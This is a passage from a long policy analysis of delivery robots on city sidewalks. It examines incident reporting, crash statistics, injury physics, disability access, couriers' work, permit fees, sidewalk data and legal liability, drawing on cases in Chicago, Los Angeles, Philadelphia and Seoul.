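Under Chicago's permit, companies have to report injuries, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The most common complaint in the petition, however, was obstruction, and a robot that stops in the middle of a sidewalk usually injures nobody. The companies could report every injury honestly while petition signers gave true accounts of blocked sidewalks. Adding the injury reports to the petition complaints would therefore be meaningless, and comparing the two counts isn't much better.

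The petition's total also includes entries that aren't incidents. The petition page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), mentions that some people used the field to raise concerns about surveillance. It also asks readers to support a pause, so people who passed a robot without trouble have little reason to write anything.

Some events probably appear in both counts. Government Technology describes a 33-year-old man who tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. Serve said the man had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim. CBS News describes a petition signer who stumbled over a robot, hit an eyelid on its flag and also needed stitches. If they are the same person, one injury may have produced a company report, a petition entry and two news stories.

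Nobody knows how many people passed a robot without incident, so the petition's total can't be turned into a rate. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward was among the first to have the robots, told Axios that residents had sent only "a handful of questions". That could mean there were few problems, or that people don't think of writing to an alderman about a robot. In December 2025 the city added a category for robots to its 311 complaint line, according to GRASP Lab. Those records should be better evidence than the petition because the line isn't attached to a campaign, but they leave out everyone who doesn't call.

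### Two bus shelters and a traffic jam

On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later a Coco robot broke the glass of another. Neither crash hurt anyone.

The companies gave different explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same moment and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. Coco said that a remote operator had decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter, and that dull light had hidden the glass from the sensors. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that dirt and snow make glass easier for a robot to detect in winter, and that rain can make it transparent again. The weather was cloudy and near freezing at both crashes.

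Coco's crash should make legislators wary of relying on a human monitor, because the human made the mistake. Serve has since slowed its robots near bus shelters, and Coco has told its operators never to drive through one. Each company fixed only its own fleet. A shared test with a pane of clean glass would cover all of them, which is a reason to favor national approval or a joint standard.

On August 31, 2026, a runner filmed several Coco robots clustered on a Chicago sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported the company's explanation that an error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station for the day. A city can deal with this by controlling where a company puts its depots and how many robots leave at a time. Smaller clusters also form at dinner time. An employee at a Lincoln Park restaurant told ABC7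 Chicago that several robots sometimes wait outside and take up a lot of the sidewalk (*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*).

### Bumps that never reach a record

In the spring of 2026, a robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into a pedestrian in Philadelphia from behind two or three times, leaving a scratch. She made about ten calls over half a day to Uber, the robot's maker Avride, a state consumer office and the city, and most of the people she reached did not know who handled such complaints.

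Pennsylvania requires companies to report an incident to the state transport department within 24 hours, and Avride did so. Its report was the first official one of its kind in the state, where the law has allowed delivery robots since 2020. The public can also write to the department, but hardly anyone seems to know that. Avride publishes no figures on incidents in the cities where it operates.

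No federal agency fills the gap. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, it suggested asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles. NHTSA replied that a slow robot that mostly uses sidewalks is not a motor vehicle under its statute, and referred the matter to state and local authorities.

Even serious injuries can take years to become public. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) reported in May that a Jersey City cyclist broke a shoulder and suffered a head injury after a robot pulled into the street. The cyclist's lawyer thought it might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. In July, a former parking attendant at Arizona State University sued over an earlier incident, in September 2023. The complaint alleges that a Starship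 robot suddenly reversed into the attendant, then aged 73, and caused permanent injuries, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026).

Both accounts come from people who are suing, and no court has ruled on them. But if the Arizona account is accurate, a serious injury stayed out of the public debate for almost three years while several states and cities were writing rules. That would support the Boston workshop's proposal for a common incident report, and it would weaken any claim that robots are safe because no injuries have been in the news.

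### What one crash in a million miles can show

After the March crash, Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, said it was the first time in more than a million miles of deliveries that one of its robots had hit a structure like that. With only one such crash, the true rate is very uncertain.

If a company records one crash in a million miles, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true crash rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million miles. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower end. If the true rate were 5.6, the chance of one crash or none in a million miles would be only about 2.5 percent. If it were 0.025, the chance of any crash would also be about 2.5 percent.

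Even this range is probably too narrow, because the method assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, and the two shelter crashes came two days apart in similar weather. Hansen's figure covers the whole Coco fleet, and Chicago contributed little to it, since Coco and Serve together drove fewer than 30,000 miles there in 2025. The figure may therefore reflect streets in Los Angeles more than those in Chicago.

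The definition of an incident matters at least as much. If the "handful" that the companies reported in Chicago was five, the rate there was about 170 incidents per million miles, more than a hundred times Coco's figure for structures. The two figures are compatible because the Chicago total includes falls and vandalism. A company can choose whichever definition suits it, so a city should write its own.

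More miles would narrow the interval. Ten crashes in ten million miles would still average one per million, but the interval would shrink to between about 0.5 and 1.8. Starship and Serve together may already have driven enough miles for this calculation. Chicago receives monthly reports from both of its operators, according to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). The city could publish each month's miles and collisions.

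If the public's reports included dates and places too, a city could match them against company reports and estimate how many incidents appear in neither. For example, if companies reported 20 collisions in a year, residents reported 30, and 6 were on both lists, residents would have reported 6 of the companies' 20, or 30 percent. If they reported about the same share of all collisions, there would have been around 100 in total. The estimate is reliable only if the lists are fairly independent. When injured people complain to both the company and the city, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low.

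### Energy, speed and weight

Supporters of delivery robots point out that the robots carry much less kinetic energy than cars. Kinetic energy is half an object's mass times the square of its speed. Supply Chain Dive reported limits of 500 pounds at 4 miles per hour in Georgia and 80 pounds at 10 miles per hour in New Hampshire, though either state may have changed its weight limit since. A robot at either limit would carry about 360 joules. A 4,000-pound car at 25 miles per hour carries about 113,000 joules, more than 300 times as much.

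Robots at those two limits aren't equally dangerous to a pedestrian, though. When a robot hits someone who is free to move, only part of its energy goes into the impact, and the rest keeps both of them moving. Engineers calculate that part by replacing the robot's mass in the formula with the product of the robot's and the person's masses divided by their sum. The table shows the results for a stationary child of 15 kilograms (33 pounds).

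| Machine | Energy it carries | Energy of the impact with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lb robot at 4 mph | 360 joules | 22 joules |
| 80 lb robot at 10 mph | 360 joules | 106 joules |
| 100 lb robot at 5 mph, the Los Angeles limits | 113 joules | 28 joules |
| 4,000 lb car at 25 mph | 113,000 joules | 930 joules |

The light, fast robot hits the child almost five times as hard as the heavy, slow one. The car hits about nine times as hard as the fast robot, a much smaller ratio than 300. The calculation treats the child as a single block and leaves out the danger of a machine running over a person or pinning someone against a wall, where weight matters a great deal.

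Crash tests support the emphasis on speed. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility device into a 15-kilogram child dummy and an 81.5-kilogram adult dummy at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 meters per second. The device weighed 60 kilograms alone, about as much as a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kilograms with a dummy riding on it.

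At 3.1 meters per second (6.9 miles per hour), the 60-kilogram device gave the child an estimated 32 percent chance of a serious chest injury, and the heavier version a 51 percent chance. At the two lower speeds, the impact itself carried no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest. The adult's chance of a broken shin rose from 8 percent at the lowest speed to 15 percent at the middle speed and 33 percent at the highest. In a computer model of head impacts, the robot's mass made little difference above 20 kilograms.

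Coral Gables' limit of 7 miles per hour is almost exactly the speed that produced the worst results in the laboratory. Japan's limit of 6 kilometers per hour is only slightly above the middle test speed, so its decision to cap speed but not weight seems fairly sound. Arizona allows 12 miles per hour and Florida 10, both well above any speed tested. Pedestrians' own movement also matters, since someone walking at 3 miles per hour straight toward a robot moving at 5 meets it at 8.

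The percentages apply only to a collision without braking, which should be rare if the sensors work. Paez-Granados and Billard also modeled only one size of child and one of adult, and warned that data on children's chest injuries are scarce. Besides a lower speed limit, they suggested that robots could slow down in crowds and near vulnerable people, and that makers could cover them with something soft. In the model, a rubber surface cut the standard head-injury score by up to 93 percent. Cities are well placed to set speed limits, but a padding rule belongs in a state or national standard, for the same reason as rules on lights and alerts.

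A robot's kinetic energy doesn't account for the harm when people trip over it or ride into it. A parked robot has no kinetic energy, but an 80-kilogram adult who trips over it releases roughly 700 joules in falling, about twice what either robot in the comparison carries. A cyclist at 15 miles per hour brings about 2,000 joules to a collision, whatever the robot's speed. In seven of the 14 trials with the child dummy, the fall after the impact would have caused a serious head injury, and a fall at low speed was about as dangerous as one at high speed. A dummy can't catch itself, so these results show how bad a fall can be but give little indication of how often a bump causes one.

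### What the law requires of a sidewalk

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires cities to make their sidewalks usable by people with disabilities. Federal regulations also require public bodies to keep accessible routes in working order, except for isolated or temporary interruptions for maintenance or repairs. A robot making a delivery isn't doing maintenance, but the rule is mainly aimed at lasting faults such as a broken ramp, and it is much less clear how it applies to an obstacle that moves away after a minute.

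The US Access Board, which writes federal accessibility guidelines, called in 2023 for at least 48 inches of clear width on public sidewalks. Its guidelines bind cities only where another federal agency has adopted them. Starship's robot is about 57 centimeters (22 inches) wide. It leaves 26 inches clear on a 48-inch sidewalk if it stops at the very edge. The federal design standards for buildings let an accessible route narrow to 32 inches at a single point, such as a doorway. With that 32-inch minimum, a wheelchair user needs a sidewalk about 55 inches wide to pass Starship's robot, and 60 inches to pass one as wide as FedEx's canceled Roxo.

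A city could use a figure like this to decide which blocks to close to robots, as West Hollywood did with its substandard sidewalks. A robot is safest in a crash test when it is stopped, but that is also when it most obstructs a narrow path.

### Robots in the way

Robots have blocked disabled pedestrians in several well-documented cases. In one, a robot stopped on a curb cut, the small ramp between sidewalk and street, and kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the road. After she described this online, the company briefly took the robot out of service. Some people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her.

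Girma, a deafblind disability rights lawyer, was walking with a guide dog in Mountain View, California, when a Starship robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose (Girma 2020). Girma waited for it to detect a pedestrian and go around, but it did not move. Stopping for someone in front is correct by Starship's account of how its robots behave, but a guide dog user still has to work out what the obstacle is and whether it is about to move.

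In West Hollywood in September 2025, a Serve robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. It then braked suddenly and the two collided. Chaney told ABC7 Los Angeles that the robot also backed into his scooter (*Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter*, 2025). *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (Disability Scoop, 2025) reports that a video of the incident had more than 26 million views within two weeks and brought Chaney hateful attacks as well as support. People who saw what happened to the complainants in these cases may well decide not to report their own incidents, which is another reason to expect underreporting.

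Han, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the problem more systematically in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*. They interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, by video call for about an hour each. The participants saw film and pictures of delivery robots and discussed features such as size, speed and how the robots get past pedestrians. The researchers then interviewed eight roboticists, four from companies and four from universities, and held four design workshops, each pairing one disabled participant with one roboticist.

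All 15 disabled participants worried about scarce space and about competing with robots for curb cuts. Ten described what they might have to do if a robot didn't make way. Five would back up or leave the sidewalk, though getting back on can be hard. Others would move onto grass, where a wheelchair can sink, or change their route. Fourteen reacted negatively to a picture of several robots together. Some hesitated even though the picture showed room to pass, because they couldn't judge the gap or predict what the robots would do.

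Three participants pointed out that a robot that stops, the usual answer to these worries, may still block a wheelchair's path. Turning a manual wheelchair around an obstacle takes effort and careful steering. A rule requiring robots to yield would help these pedestrians more if it also specified where the robot must wait.

The roboticists said that companies often deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong. The disabled participants had no common preference on design. Large robots frightened some people and took up more room, while small ones were harder to see from a distance. Several people wanted a button or voice command to make a robot leave the sidewalk.

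Han and colleagues show what people expect and fear from robots, not how often those things happen. The sample was small, with an average age under 33, and the participants were reacting to pictures and videos. Four in five were interested in using delivery robots, though participants thought that delivery alone did too little for disabled people, and some liked the idea of robots that clear snow. Participants almost unanimously disliked groups of robots, which opponents of robots can cite and which is also an argument for a cap on robots per block.

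Robots might also make sidewalks easier to use. Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reported that Coco would send data on sidewalk hazards to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. If this works, it will help only people who use the app on streets where Coco's robots run. A city could require the same data as a permit condition and share it with other apps.

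### What researchers saw on the street

Studies in two countries found that people tend to give way to robots. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed commercial delivery robots on foot through the working day in Seoul, taking notes and interviewing the people they met. They spent a week in a crowded central district that about 650,000 people pass through each day, and a week in a quieter new district of offices and homes.

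Pedestrians consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. A robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice asking to pass only when a person was in its way, and stayed silent in front of boxes, banners, dogs and other robots. In the crowded district, people walked fast, looking ahead, and the knee-high robots often caused near-collisions or last-second sidesteps. Office workers on their way to lunch called the robots a nuisance, while some coming back patted them. People who worked on the street all day were mostly not bothered.

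Cheon and Shin wrote the paper to explain their method, and they describe the findings as partial. They don't count near-collisions, so the paper can't be used to calculate a rate. The study is still relevant to the US statutes that require robots to yield, because if everyone steps aside before a robot has to yield, the duty is never tested and an operator can truthfully report no violations.

*Robots Among Us* reports similar findings from San José, California, where the robots were too hesitant rather than too insistent. The study combined observation at two locations with interviews of 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organizations. The robots stopped often, and people who seemed confused or curious moved around them or changed direction to avoid a collision.

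Han and colleagues summarize earlier studies that found other kinds of conflict. On a college campus, Gehrke and colleagues saw robots cross people's paths and create potentially unsafe conditions, particularly for cyclists. The Jersey City crash fits that finding, and the risk to cyclists matters more now that Coco's newest robot can use bike lanes. Weinberg and colleagues watched robots in a US city get stuck and block part of the sidewalk, and saw dogs bark or lunge at the robots.

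The most reassuring results come from Kiwibot's trials in Pittsburgh, Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County, where the robots completed more than 3,000 trips with no reported pedestrian safety incidents, according to the Knight Foundation's *New report outlines roadmap for cities to deploy autonomous delivery technology*. The foundation paid for the trials as part of a $5.25 million program. *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose*, from the Urbanism Next Center at the University of Oregon, evaluates them.

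When no incidents occur in a series of trips, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of trips. For these 3,000 trips, that is one incident per 1,000. At that rate, Starship's ten million deliveries would have produced 10,000 incidents. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 trips are too few to show that. Nearly a third of them were probably the simulated deliveries in Pittsburgh, and the total covers only incidents that somebody reported.

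Poor sidewalks stopped Kiwibot's robots in Pittsburgh and were a problem across the pilots. Carey (2022) reported in *Pilot results* that the design and upkeep of streets might hold back larger deployments. The same faults stop wheelchairs. Cities can use this finding to argue for deciding block by block where to allow robots. Companies that want better sidewalks for their robots share that interest with disabled residents, but the two groups' interests can conflict where robots and residents meet on a narrow stretch.

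Location mattered in New York too. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 hours of tests at two plazas with two robotic trash barrels steered by hidden researchers. When the team temporarily moved to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby, people repeatedly complained that the robots were a danger.

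A city could measure obstruction directly by paying observers to follow robots, as Cheon and Shin did, and count how often the robots block people. If they watched 300 meetings between a robot and a wheelchair user and saw no one blocked, the city could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Washington, DC, already tests how robots behave around disabled pedestrians before it issues a permit, and its inspectors could do the counting on ordinary streets afterward.

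## What residents gain and what companies pay

Robot companies and their supporters say that delivery robots replace car trips, make delivery quicker and cheaper, reach people who cannot easily go out and bring restaurants more orders. Most of the figures behind these claims come from the companies. Couriers, shop staff and people on crowded blocks bear the losses, and few cities charge the companies much for these losses.

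### Which trip does the robot replace?

In August 2026 Coco argued to the Culver City council against using a car to deliver a one-pound burrito less than a mile, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*. Robots do reduce emissions when a courier would otherwise have driven, but only by a small amount. Serve told CBS News that it had made over 17,000 deliveries in Glendale in a little more than a year. In West Hollywood's pilot the average trip was 0.74 miles, according to WEHOonline. A typical American car emits around 400 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. If the Glendale trips were about as long as West Hollywood's, and each replaced a separate round trip by car, the robots saved about 10 tonnes, roughly what two such cars emit in a year.

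Some of those trips would have produced little carbon anyway. Suppose that of every ten robot orders, five would have needed a separate car trip, two would have shared a car with another order, and three would have gone by bicycle or on foot. The carbon saving is then about half what it would be if every order replaced a separate car trip, before counting emissions from powering the robots and from any vans that collect broken ones.

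Serve and Coco told Culver City that robots can cut local delivery emissions by 16 percent on average. A Washington State University news release gives the same figure for carbon, along with a 29 percent cut in congestion, and credits both to other research. The two 16 percent figures probably come from the same source, so the companies' number looks more like a general estimate than a measurement of their own fleets. To cut a city's delivery emissions by 16 percent, robots would have to replace car trips that produce at least that share.

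Independent studies support part of the companies' case. University of Michigan researchers compared ways to get 36 grocery items home and found that a sidewalk robot had the lowest emissions for trips within its 2-mile range. An earlier University of Michigan study of 12 suburban parcel deliveries found that robots and automation contributed less than 20 percent of a package's footprint, and that most of it came from the vehicle. Electric vehicles could therefore achieve much of the same reduction, and the robots' advantage will shrink as couriers switch to them. Boston plans to ask about late-night deliveries on college campuses, which is more useful than asking for a citywide average because it specifies which trips robots would replace. Cities could also ask the delivery platforms how many of their couriers drive.

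### Faster, cheaper and to the door?

Robot deliveries in West Hollywood took 36 minutes on average. A 0.74-mile trip takes about nine minutes at 5 miles per hour, so if the 36 minutes ran from order to handover, travel was about a quarter of the total. Doubling the robot's speed would save the customer less than five minutes, which is a weak reason to raise a speed limit.

Pew Charitable Trusts (2016) reported that Starship promised delivery for as little as $1 a trip. Ten years later, according to Next City, companies are counting on advertising to make their robots competitive with ordinary delivery. This suggests that the trips alone are not yet cheap enough. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center cites a study by Klar, Arvidsson and Rudmark (2025) in which robots cut operating costs by up to 57 percent and energy use by up to 42 percent. The study is about dividing deliveries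 between robots and vans, so its results may not apply to a restaurant that sends out one dinner at a time. Even where costs fall, the company or the platform may keep the savings.

The claim that robots help people who cannot go out has the weakest evidence so far. A robot usually stops short of the door, and the robots in Seoul could not ride elevators without human help. Robots could still help people who can reach the street but not the shop, such as some wheelchair users, but someone ill in bed on the fourth floor needs a courier. A city could test this by asking operators to survey their customers, which Los Angeles can already require under its permit.

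### Two orders a week

Serve's Glendale deliveries came from over 170 restaurants, averaging about 100 each, or fewer than two a week. Some customers would have ordered anyway and had a courier deliver the food, so each restaurant's gain is small. Serve told the Glendale council that 90 percent of its business partners were "mom and pop shops", according to Crescenta Valley Weekly.

Shop owners in Seoul described similar benefits. A few reported modest increases in sales, and most valued the publicity. One salad shop owner joined because people saw the shop's sticker on the robot and taking part was free.

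### The people who keep the robots moving

Cheon and Shin (2026) interviewed the Seoul owners for *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, a study of the human work behind delivery robots. As in their paper on pedestrians giving way, they followed robots on foot through two Seoul districts where the machines had operated with state support for at least 18 months. In more than 120 hours of fieldwork, they interviewed field operators and the owners or staff of 15 businesses. They also spoke informally with more than 30 people who regularly shared the street with the robots, such as motorcycle couriers, cleaners and building managers. They then sorted their notes and transcripts into themes.

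The robots appeared to travel alone, but workers in casual clothes and face masks followed them, using phones and controllers to adjust their routes and speeds. When a robot reached a customer, the worker hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer struggled. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Workers also drove the robots by hand to their waiting places each morning.

Shop staff had taken on work that couriers used to do. They entered preparation times in a separate app, carried the food outside and loaded it. If an order was too big, they split it and called a second robot. "Delivery riders just come in and grab the order," one café owner said. When staff were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and then the company called them. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders at busy times.

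Cheon and Shin conclude that robots reorganize labor instead of replacing it. Their evidence clearly shows that robots create work for other people, but they did not count courier orders or hours before and after the robots arrived, so they cannot show that couriers lost no work. The sites were also showcases, where a company has good reason to hide a failure quickly. A company running 500 robots commercially could not afford an escort for each. The finding about shop work is the most likely to hold elsewhere, because restaurants that use Serve's robots also have to load the food.

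Strangers help the robots without being paid. Couriers in Seoul moved their carts when they knew two robots were due. In Kiwibot's four-city pilot in the United States, people set robots upright after the robots tripped, according to Streetsblog California (2022). If a permit required operators to report every time a robot needed in-person help, a city would have a fairly good measure of how much the fleet relied on other people.

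### Couriers' jobs

Motorcycle couriers in Seoul did not see the robots as competitors. They thought the machines were too slow, too small and useless in the rain. Officials in Los Angeles are more worried. A council committee report quoted in the Palisadian-Post recorded the fear that automation "will destroy jobs", and ABC7 reported similar concerns among Glendale council members.

Couriers probably lose little work to robots at the present scale. If a courier completes two deliveries an hour, Glendale's 17,000 robot deliveries replaced at most 8,500 hours of work, or about four full-time jobs. But the robots make short trips, which may be among the better-paid ones per hour for a courier on a bicycle. A fleet ten times as large would seriously affect couriers in a city of Glendale's size.

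The companies say they provide jobs in return. Culver City reported that representatives of Serve and Coco cited more than 150 staff in the Los Angeles region. The figure doesn't show how many of these jobs went to former couriers, what they pay or how many are remote supervisors. Los Angeles could find out, because LADOT's rules require applicants to list the names and locations of all their remote operators and to answer city surveys about job creation. The city shouldn't count a supervisor's job in another country as a local gain.

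### What each kind of fee encourages

| Charge | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flat yearly permit | Los Angeles robots: $10,000 for up to 50, $20,000 above that | Favors large fleets |
| Daily charge per robot | West Hollywood: $4, as the city's share of advertising | Favors fewer, busier robots |
| Charge per trip | Los Angeles scooters, with rates that vary by area | Moves vehicles to cheap or free areas |
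| Share of revenue | West Hollywood's earlier bike-share pilot: 3 percent of fares | Gives the city a stake in growth |
| Penalty per breach | West Hollywood: disability access and closed zones | Rewards careful operation |

Under the Los Angeles flat fee, a company with 50 robots pays $200 for each, while one with 500 would pay $40 for each. LADOT may charge more when a company revises its permit to expand, so the larger company's cost could be higher. West Hollywood's $4 a day comes to $1,460 a year for a robot that is out every day. A daily charge, unlike a flat fee, gives a company a reason to take idle robots off the street, which also helps with crowding.

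Los Angeles has been considering changes to its flat fee since Hernandez's 2025 motion, which asked LADOT to look at per-trip fees, utilization fees and a tiered schedule for advertising. One option is to charge for every trip instead, according to LAist. Serve says it already pays fees in Los Angeles, Chicago and West Hollywood and is open to similar arrangements elsewhere.

Trip fees can fall short of a program's costs, as they did with scooters in Los Angeles. The city charged less, or nothing, for trips in poorer areas to attract scooters there. This worked for residents, but as operators kept adding scooters in those areas, the fees no longer covered the program's costs, according to Los Angeles City Council (2026). In 2024–25 the program brought in $583,214, about 20 percent of its cost, according to Szabo (2026), a report by the city's chief administrative officer. An amendment from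 the transportation committee's chair would have combined a $150,000 permit with a base fee of 20 cents a trip (Los Angeles City Council). A permit at that price would keep small companies out.

Robots make far fewer trips than scooters, so trip fees would raise even less. At 20 cents each, Glendale's 17,000 deliveries would have brought in $3,400. Covering an inspector who cost the city $100,000 a year would take a fee of nearly $6 per delivery, which might be enough to end the service. Philadelphia councilmember Jeffery Young has proposed a surcharge of $1,000 on robot deliveries. Ouellette (2026) points out in *Ten years after Philly killed hitchBOT, the robots are back* that this would amount to a ban. A council that wants a ban should vote for one openly, so that residents can judge it as one.

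Advertising is the most tempting source of money because the revenue grows with the fleet. The Los Angeles rules allow robots to carry ads only for the operator and its customers, but they define a customer as anyone who contracts for the operator's services. A film studio that buys an ad could therefore claim to be a customer, and Hernandez says companies have started carrying ads for movies and shows. A higher fee helps residents who dislike mobile billboards only if it deters advertisers.

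None of these charges is based directly on crowding. A robot outside a busy restaurant at noon may get in people's way much more than the same robot on an empty street at ten in the morning. Los Angeles could set a utilization fee by block and hour, and charge nothing where there is plenty of room, using the location data it already collects.

### What West Hollywood's money would buy

West Hollywood had delivery robots for five years before it charged for them in this way. Its first agreement had no penalties. By February 2024 the pilot had recorded only seven complaints in 31,000 deliveries. In 2025, however, members of the public complained to the city's Disabilities Advisory Board about blocked sidewalks, weak oversight and lack of revenue (City of West Hollywood). Either the problems came later or people had not known where to report them.

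The City of West Hollywood's *City Council Agenda* (2025) lists the new robot ordinance for a first vote on December 1, with operating agreements to start on January 1, 2026. The companies now pay annual fees, penalties for breaches and the $4 advertising charge, all of which goes into a fund for accessibility improvements.

Next City credits the widely repeated estimate of $40,000 to $80,000 a year to a December report, most likely the one city staff wrote for that vote. Ouellette attributes the whole amount to advertising, while Next City says the program could generate that much. Advertising alone could produce it if 27 to 55 robots operated every day of the year. In spring 2026, a city planner said the program had been running for only three months, too short a time to check the estimate.

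At an assumed price of $30 per square foot, replacing a five-foot-wide sidewalk costs $150 per foot of length. The fund would pay for about 270 to 530 feet a year, roughly one side of a city block, or half that if the city's real cost is twice as high. On the same December agenda, the council was due to consider adding $300,000 to the grant for a single street project. The robot fund would take about four to eight years to raise that amount.

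The money could still do some good if the city spent it on small, well-chosen repairs. In the Venice district of Los Angeles, Coco found that a few missing curb ramps made whole blocks inaccessible to wheelchairs and its robots. Los Angeles added three ramps on Abbot Kinney Boulevard, and the area became much easier to get around. A fund the size of West Hollywood's might pay for a few ramps a year.

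### How much a city may charge

State law can set a maximum for local fees, and local budget rules can set a minimum. Iowa forbids local robot fees. California's constitution treats most local charges as taxes that need voters' approval, with exceptions that include charges for the reasonable cost of regulation and for the use of city property. A permit fee can therefore pay for inspectors but probably not for new sidewalks. Szabo's report justified higher scooter fees as a way to recover the program's costs.

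West Hollywood's advertising charge may be easier to defend because the companies accept it in an operating agreement, although a court could still ask what the charge is for. Penalties are a separate exception, so a city that wants money for repairs may do better to negotiate a contract than to raise its permit fee. By contrast, Miami-Dade's code barred a program whose fees could not cover its costs. Under such a rule, a county with few robots may need a higher fee than any operator will pay.

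### Sidewalk data in return for access

Robot companies increasingly offer cities information as well as money. Robot.com recorded about 35,000 data points on sidewalk conditions in 2025, including dips and raised slabs, and rated the severity of each fault. Its co-founder says Washington requires the data. Serve's robots can detect damaged ramps, uneven paving and difficult crossings, according to Roads & Bridges' *Your Burrito Robot Might Be Mapping the Future of City Sidewalks*.

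Next City found that, apart from the Venice ramps, cities did not appear to be using robot data to improve access. Even in Venice, Coco had to go through the local council office. The New Jersey center found that most delivery pilots do not seem to share sidewalk data at all, although companies promote data sharing when they propose a pilot.

Before accepting the offer, a city should check where the robots go. They travel between restaurants and customers, so a poor district with few deliveries may hardly appear on the map. West Hollywood's rules keep robots off substandard sidewalks, so the blocks with the worst sidewalks would be missing too. City staff could survey a sample of blocks on foot and compare the results with the map.

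It should also check whether the robots' problems are also problems for people. A Serve manager said that what is safer for robots is "of course, safer for pedestrians", and this is true of adding a missing curb ramp. In Seoul, however, tactile paving repeatedly disrupted the robots' movement. Blind people use those raised tiles to find their way, so a city that fixed whatever slowed the robots could remove something blind residents need.

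The contract matters as much as the map. It should let the city keep and publish the data after the company leaves, and it should keep images of passers-by out of that data. Hoboken, New Jersey, bars its survey robots from storing personal information. The city also needs a repair budget, because someone who trips on a fault the city had recorded but not fixed may have a stronger legal case.

Other cities can also use Hoboken's method to judge what the data is worth. In the summer of 2026, Hoboken ran a two-month survey with robots used only to record sidewalks and curb ramps. A city can ask for a quote for a similar survey and compare the price with the fees and sidewalk space it would give up for the data. If the survey is cheaper, the city can buy it and decide on delivery robots separately.

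## Who answers when a robot does harm or breaks a rule

When a man in Chicago tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches, the company "processed" a claim on his behalf, but it is unclear whether anyone paid him. Few such claims become public, so a hypothetical one is more useful for showing how the law works. Suppose a woman steps out of a shop in Missouri just after sunset, trips over a delivery robot that has stopped in the middle of the sidewalk, and breaks her wrist. A few seconds later the robot drives off.

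### Finding the company behind the robot

Missouri requires every robot to display a unique number and some means of identifying its operator, which helps only if somebody reads the number in time. In October 2025, the cyclist Conor Shannon lost consciousness after he and an Avride robot collided in Jersey City. A witness, Sarah Ahern, blocked the robot with a leg and photographed it before it drove on, according to News 12. In Tempe, Arizona, the Starship robot that allegedly knocked down the parking attendant Trudy Perez in 2023 also drove away, then reversed a second time, according to the police report cited in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

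A driver who injures someone and leaves the scene commits a crime. Hit-and-run laws cover people driving vehicles, though, and under Missouri's statute a delivery robot is not a vehicle. The statute does not require a robot that injures someone to wait until a remote supervisor has checked on the person. A legislature could easily add that duty.

People can use the number on the robot to find its operator. The text at Counsel Stack defines the operator as "an entity or its agent that exercises physical control or monitoring" over the robot's navigation and operation. An agent is a person the company puts in charge of navigating the robot, such as a remote supervisor. The definition excludes anyone who orders or receives a delivery, or who "merely arranges for and dispatches" the robot. The customer and the restaurant are therefore not operators, and the delivery platform probably isn't either.

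Whether the exclusion covers a platform depends on the word "merely". An app that only passes on an order fits the exclusion well, while one that sets the delivery time and puts its name on the robot has a weaker case. The definition determines only who owes the statute's duties, such as carrying insurance, and doesn't give platforms immunity from ordinary negligence claims. Shannon hired a lawyer to sue Uber as well as Avride, so a New Jersey court may have to consider what a platform owes to people its deliveries injure.

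### The company has the video

A recording of the woman's fall probably exists. Coco's robots, for example, have five cameras that are always on, and Coco and Serve both say they review video when someone reports a safety issue, according to CBS News. But the company holds the recording, while the woman has her medical records and perhaps a photograph or a witness.

The police can sometimes get the video for her. Starship gave Arizona State University's police the robot's footage of the Perez incident. In Philadelphia, a 311 dispatcher suggested that Li Gordon-Washington, the pedestrian whom an Avride robot had bumped, file a police report to obtain the video. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that she thought this would waste police resources. Missouri police need a subpoena for images that identify people. If they don't investigate the woman's broken wrist, she has to sue first and then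 demand the video in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The statute doesn't require the operator to keep its recordings for any set period, so her lawyer should immediately ask the company in writing to preserve them.

A city may not be much help in getting information either. Under the Los Angeles permit application, the operator promises to pay the city's legal costs if someone sues because the city refused to release the company's trade secrets or its customers' personal data. Refusing therefore costs the city little.

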